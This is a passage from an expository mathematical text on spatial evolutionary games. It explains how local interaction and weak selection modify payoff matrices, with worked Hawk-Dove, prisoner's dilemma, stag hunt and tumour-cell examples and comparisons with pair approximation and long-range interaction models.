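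The payoffs change because neighbours tend to share ancestors. If w is zero, fitness plays no role and each replacement copies the strategy of a random neighbour, which probabilists call the voter model. An individual's line of descent, followed back in time, is a random walk on the lattice. Two individuals whose lines meet have a common ancestor and use the same strategy. On the cubic lattice, the lines of two neighbours meet with probability 0.34. Two neighbours therefore use different strategies only 66% as often as two random members of a population with the same share of each strategy.

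When w is small, selection is much slower than this copying, so the population has time to reach the voter model's pattern of relatedness before the shares change much. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) emphasises that, under weak selection, the clusters influence the game but form independently of it. The same few probabilities therefore give the correction for every payoff matrix.

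Under the birth–death rule, three individuals matter: the parent, the neighbour that its offspring replaces, and an opponent of the parent. Selection has an effect only if the parent and the replaced neighbour use different strategies, so they must have different ancestors. In that case, the opponent is

- unrelated to both about half the time
- related to the parent about a quarter of the time
- related to the replaced neighbour, or that neighbour itself, about a quarter of the time

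An i-user that competes with a j-user thus gets half its payoff from random opponents, a quarter from other i-users and a quarter from j-users. Its effective payoff is

½(Ap)_i + ¼a_ii + ¼a_ij.

The modified matrix expresses the same thing:

b_ij = a_ij + θ(a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj), with θ ≈ ½.

In each pair of strategies, the correction favours the risk-dominant one, for which the sum in brackets is positive.

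The theorem requires at least three dimensions. In one or two dimensions, any two lineages traced back far enough eventually meet, so without selection each neighbourhood ends up with a single strategy and there is no stable local mix for selection to act on. This seriously limits the theorem's use in biology, because many habitats are nearly two-dimensional.

### How the equilibrium shifts

In the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 3, the well-mixed ESS is two thirds Hawks. Let h be the local share of Hawks. Under the birth–death rule, the effective payoffs are

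- ½(2 − 2.5h) + ¼(−0.5) + ¼(2) = 1.375 − 1.25h for Hawks
- ½(1 − h) + ¼(1) + ¼(0) = 0.75 − 0.5h for Doves

They are equal at h = 5/6. Local interaction therefore makes Hawks more common, because they gain more from meeting related Doves than they lose from meeting related Hawks.

The death–birth rule has the opposite effect. The competitors are two neighbours of an empty site, usually two steps apart on the lattice, so each one's opponents are more likely to be related to it than to its rival. The weights are about 1/2 for random opponents, 1/3 for opponents using the competitor's own strategy and 1/6 for opponents using its rival's. Doves do well against their own kind and Hawks do badly, so the equilibrium share of Hawks falls to about 45%.

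In a prisoner's dilemma, the updating rule can even determine which strategy survives. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its opponent a benefit b, while a defector does neither. Against unrelated opponents, a cooperator always earns c less than a defector. Under the death–birth rule, the difference in effective payoff is

−½c + ⅓(b − c) − ⅙(b + c) = b/6 − c.

Cooperators therefore take over if the benefit is more than six times the cost. In general, b/c has to exceed the number of neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues had already found this rule by an approximate method, and Durrett derives it from the limit theorem. Under the birth–death rule, both related groups have weight 1/4, so the benefits cancel and cooperators always lose.

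Defection is an ESS of the original game whatever the benefit of cooperation, but cooperators can displace defectors in this population, where evolutionary stability is a property of the modified game.

Part of the original stability analysis still applies. The corrections to b_ij and b_ji are equal and opposite, so they cancel in q·Bq, which equals q·Aq for every deviation q. If q·Aq is negative for every non-zero deviation, any interior equilibrium of the modified game is an ESS. Local interaction can move such an equilibrium, or push it out of the range of possible mixes, but cannot make it unstable.

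A pure strategy that is an ESS in a well-mixed population may not be one in the modified game. In a well-mixed coordination game, strategy 1 is an ESS however small its advantage α = a_11 − a_21. With θ = ½, it is an ESS of the modified game only if α exceeds β/3, where β = a_22 − a_12. If β is more than three times α, strategy 2 can spread even when it is rare everywhere.

### Does the limit work when selection is not weak?

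Nanda and Durrett (2017), in *Spatial evolutionary games with weak selection*, tested the prediction on a game from cancer research. Some tumour cells produce a growth factor and get a payoff of 1 whatever their neighbours do. Others produce none and get a payoff of λ times the share of producers among their neighbours. Without spatial structure, the share of non-producers settles at 1 − 1/λ. Nanda and Durrett simulated the birth–death rule on a cubic lattice.

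| λ | Free-riders, well mixed | Limit of weak selection | Simulation, w = 1/10 | Simulation, w = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3/2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The modified game predicts the results well even at w = 1/2, while the original game's predictions are off by more than 0.1. The modified game also predicts that both cell types persist only if λ is between 4/3 and 4, whereas in a well-mixed population they persist whenever λ exceeds 1.

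Some updating rules have no such limit. If individuals copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, only the order of the payoffs matters, so multiplying payoff differences by a small w changes nothing. *Evolutionary games on the lattice: death and birth of the fittest* (2017) analyses a related rule in which the fittest neighbour fills each empty site. When both strategies are stable in the replicator equation, the lattice population either ends up with one strategy or freezes in a pattern containing both. In the equal-rate equation on an interval, by contrast, every pattern is unstable.

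### The replicator equation on graphs

The idea of a modified game came from Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*. They considered a large network in which every individual has k neighbours and used a method called pair approximation. It tracks how often neighbours use each pair of strategies but ignores longer-range correlations. Under weak selection and the birth–death rule, the overall shares follow a replicator equation with payoffs

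b_ij = a_ij + (a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj)/(k − 2).

For the death–birth rule, the formula is

b_ij = a_ij + [(k + 1)a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − (k + 1)a_jj]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) describes these equations as very good approximations for infinitely large regular networks with negligible clustering, meaning that an individual's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other. Durrett shows that the birth–death correction has the same form as on the lattice and differs only in its factor. With six neighbours, the factor is 1/4, compared with about 1/2 on the lattice. Pair approximation treats the network as a tree, in which two lines of descent can meet in only one way, whereas a lattice has loops that give them more chances to meet.

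The two methods give these shares of Hawks for a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 3:

| Method | Birth–death | Death–birth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original replicator equation | 67% | 67% |
| Ohtsuki and Nowak, six neighbours | 75% | 46% |
| Limit on the cubic lattice | 83% | 45% |

For the prisoner's dilemma under the death–birth rule, both methods give exactly the same condition, b/c > 6.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation does not include position, so it cannot describe fronts. In *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, Cox and Durrett (2015) found when such an equation describes a lattice population. They studied N sites in d ≥ 3 dimensions, with opposite edges joined. A line of descent takes a time of order N^(2/d) to wander across the lattice, while selection of strength w acts over a time of order 1/w. If selection is much faster, the limit for large N is a reaction–diffusion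 equation. If it is much slower, but w is still far above 1/N, the limit is an ordinary differential equation. If w is far below 1/N, selection has no effect in the limit.

For a cube with 100 sites along each edge, N is a million, and the boundaries are near w = 10⁻⁴ and w = 10⁻⁶. In a coordination game with w well above 10⁻⁴, the direction in which a front moves can determine which strategy wins. Between the two boundaries, the winner depends on the strategies' overall starting shares, as in a well-mixed population, but the threshold is that of the modified game.

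The non-spatial limit also holds on irregular networks that meet certain conditions. In *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, Chen (2020) proved that the shares on such networks follow a replicator equation under the death–birth rule when w tends to zero but stays much larger than 1/N. This settled a conjecture from biology about many networks whose members have different numbers of neighbours.

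### Games with two stable states

For two strategies, the theory is complete in the limit of weak selection. If the modified game has two stable pure strategies, Durrett proves that the one with the larger range of attraction takes over when w is small enough. Under the birth–death rule, that strategy is always the risk-dominant one in the original game.

Under the death–birth rule, the strategy that is not risk-dominant can win. Suppose that two stag hunters earn 5.5 each, a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter always earns 3. Hare hunting is risk-dominant because a stag hunter earns 2.75 on average against an even mix, which is less than 3. With the death–birth weights, the stag hunter's effective payoff at equal local shares is ½(2.75) + ⅓(5.5) ≈ 3.2, which is more than 3, so stag hunting wins.

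With three strategies, the limit theorem still gives the reaction–diffusion equation, but nobody has a general method for predicting how its solutions behave. In 2014, Durrett suggested that games with two stable states were perhaps the most important open problem. A proof would have to show that a travelling wave connects the two states, determine its direction and show that solutions converge to it. The integral that gives the wave's direction for two strategies does not work when several strategies' shares change at once.

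Nanda and Durrett simulated such a case, a game between bone-destroying cells, bone-forming cells and cancer cells. Bone-destroying cells can form a stable mix with either of the other two types. The mix without cancer cells won when bone-destroying cells and cancer cells earned 1 or 1.25 from each other, and the mix with cancer cells won when they earned 1.5. The contest at 1.25 took a long time, which suggests that the front was moving slowly. Deguchi's theorem for games with a 1/2-dominant strategy does not apply here because no pure strategy is stable.

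In some rock-paper-scissors games, solutions of the replicator equation spiral outwards even after the payoffs are modified, but simulations show that all three strategies survive on the lattice. Durrett proved survival only for some games that spiral inwards, including those in which the two players' modified payoffs add up to nearly the same positive number in every contest between different strategies. In a 2018 lecture, *Spatial Evolutionary Games*, Durrett and Nanda still listed as unproved both the outcome with two stable states and survival in outward-spiralling games.

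### Interaction over long distances

The correction to the payoffs shrinks towards zero as the number of others each individual interacts with grows. Two random members of a large neighbourhood are unlikely to have a recent common ancestor, so their strategies are almost independent. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's birth–death formula, for example, the factor 1/(k − 2) falls from 1/4 with k = 6 neighbours to 1/100 with k = 102.

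Hwang, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet (2013), in *Deterministic equations for stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, derived equations for this case. Let J(x − y) be the weight that an individual at x gives to others at y, with a total weight of 1. The mix that it meets is the local average

p̄_i(x) = ∫ J(x − y) p_i(y) dy.

Its expected payoff from strategy i is (Ap̄)_i, with the original matrix A. The strategy shares then follow

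∂p_i/∂t = Σ_j [p_j r_ji − p_i r_ij],

where r_ij is the rate at which users of strategy i switch to strategy j. These rates depend on the local averages and on how individuals revise their strategies, for example by imitation or by choosing a good reply with occasional mistakes.

A simple imitation rule connects this equation to the earlier ones. Suppose that a j-user at x copies i-users at the rate

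r_ji = p̄_i {1 + (w/2)[(Ap̄)_i − (Ap̄)_j]}.

If w is zero, the equation reduces to ∂p_i/∂t = p̄_i − p_i. When the shares vary little over the range of interaction, this difference is approximately (m/2)Δp_i, where m is the variance of the interaction distance in each direction. The payoff terms add approximately w p_i [(Ap)_i − p·Ap], which gives the equal-rate equation with the original payoffs. The diffusion comes from individuals copying others at a distance, so individuals don't have to move. If the shares vary sharply within the interaction range, the diffusion term can't replace the integral.

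This derivation does not need three dimensions, so it can justify the equal-rate equation on a line or a plane. It assumes that many individuals are within the interaction range, not merely that the whole population is large.

Players' strategies can also determine how they move. In *Spatially Inhomogeneous Evolutionary Games* (Ambrosio, Fornasier, Morandotti and Savaré, 2021), each player has a position and a mixed strategy, which sets the player's velocity. The probabilities in the mixed strategy change by a replicator equation whose payoffs depend on the positions and strategies of all the other players. As the number of players grows, their distribution over positions and mixed strategies follows a transport equation, which moves the population along these velocities without random spreading. Two players at the same place may have different mixed strategies, so the local shares p_i(x)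 are not enough to describe the population.
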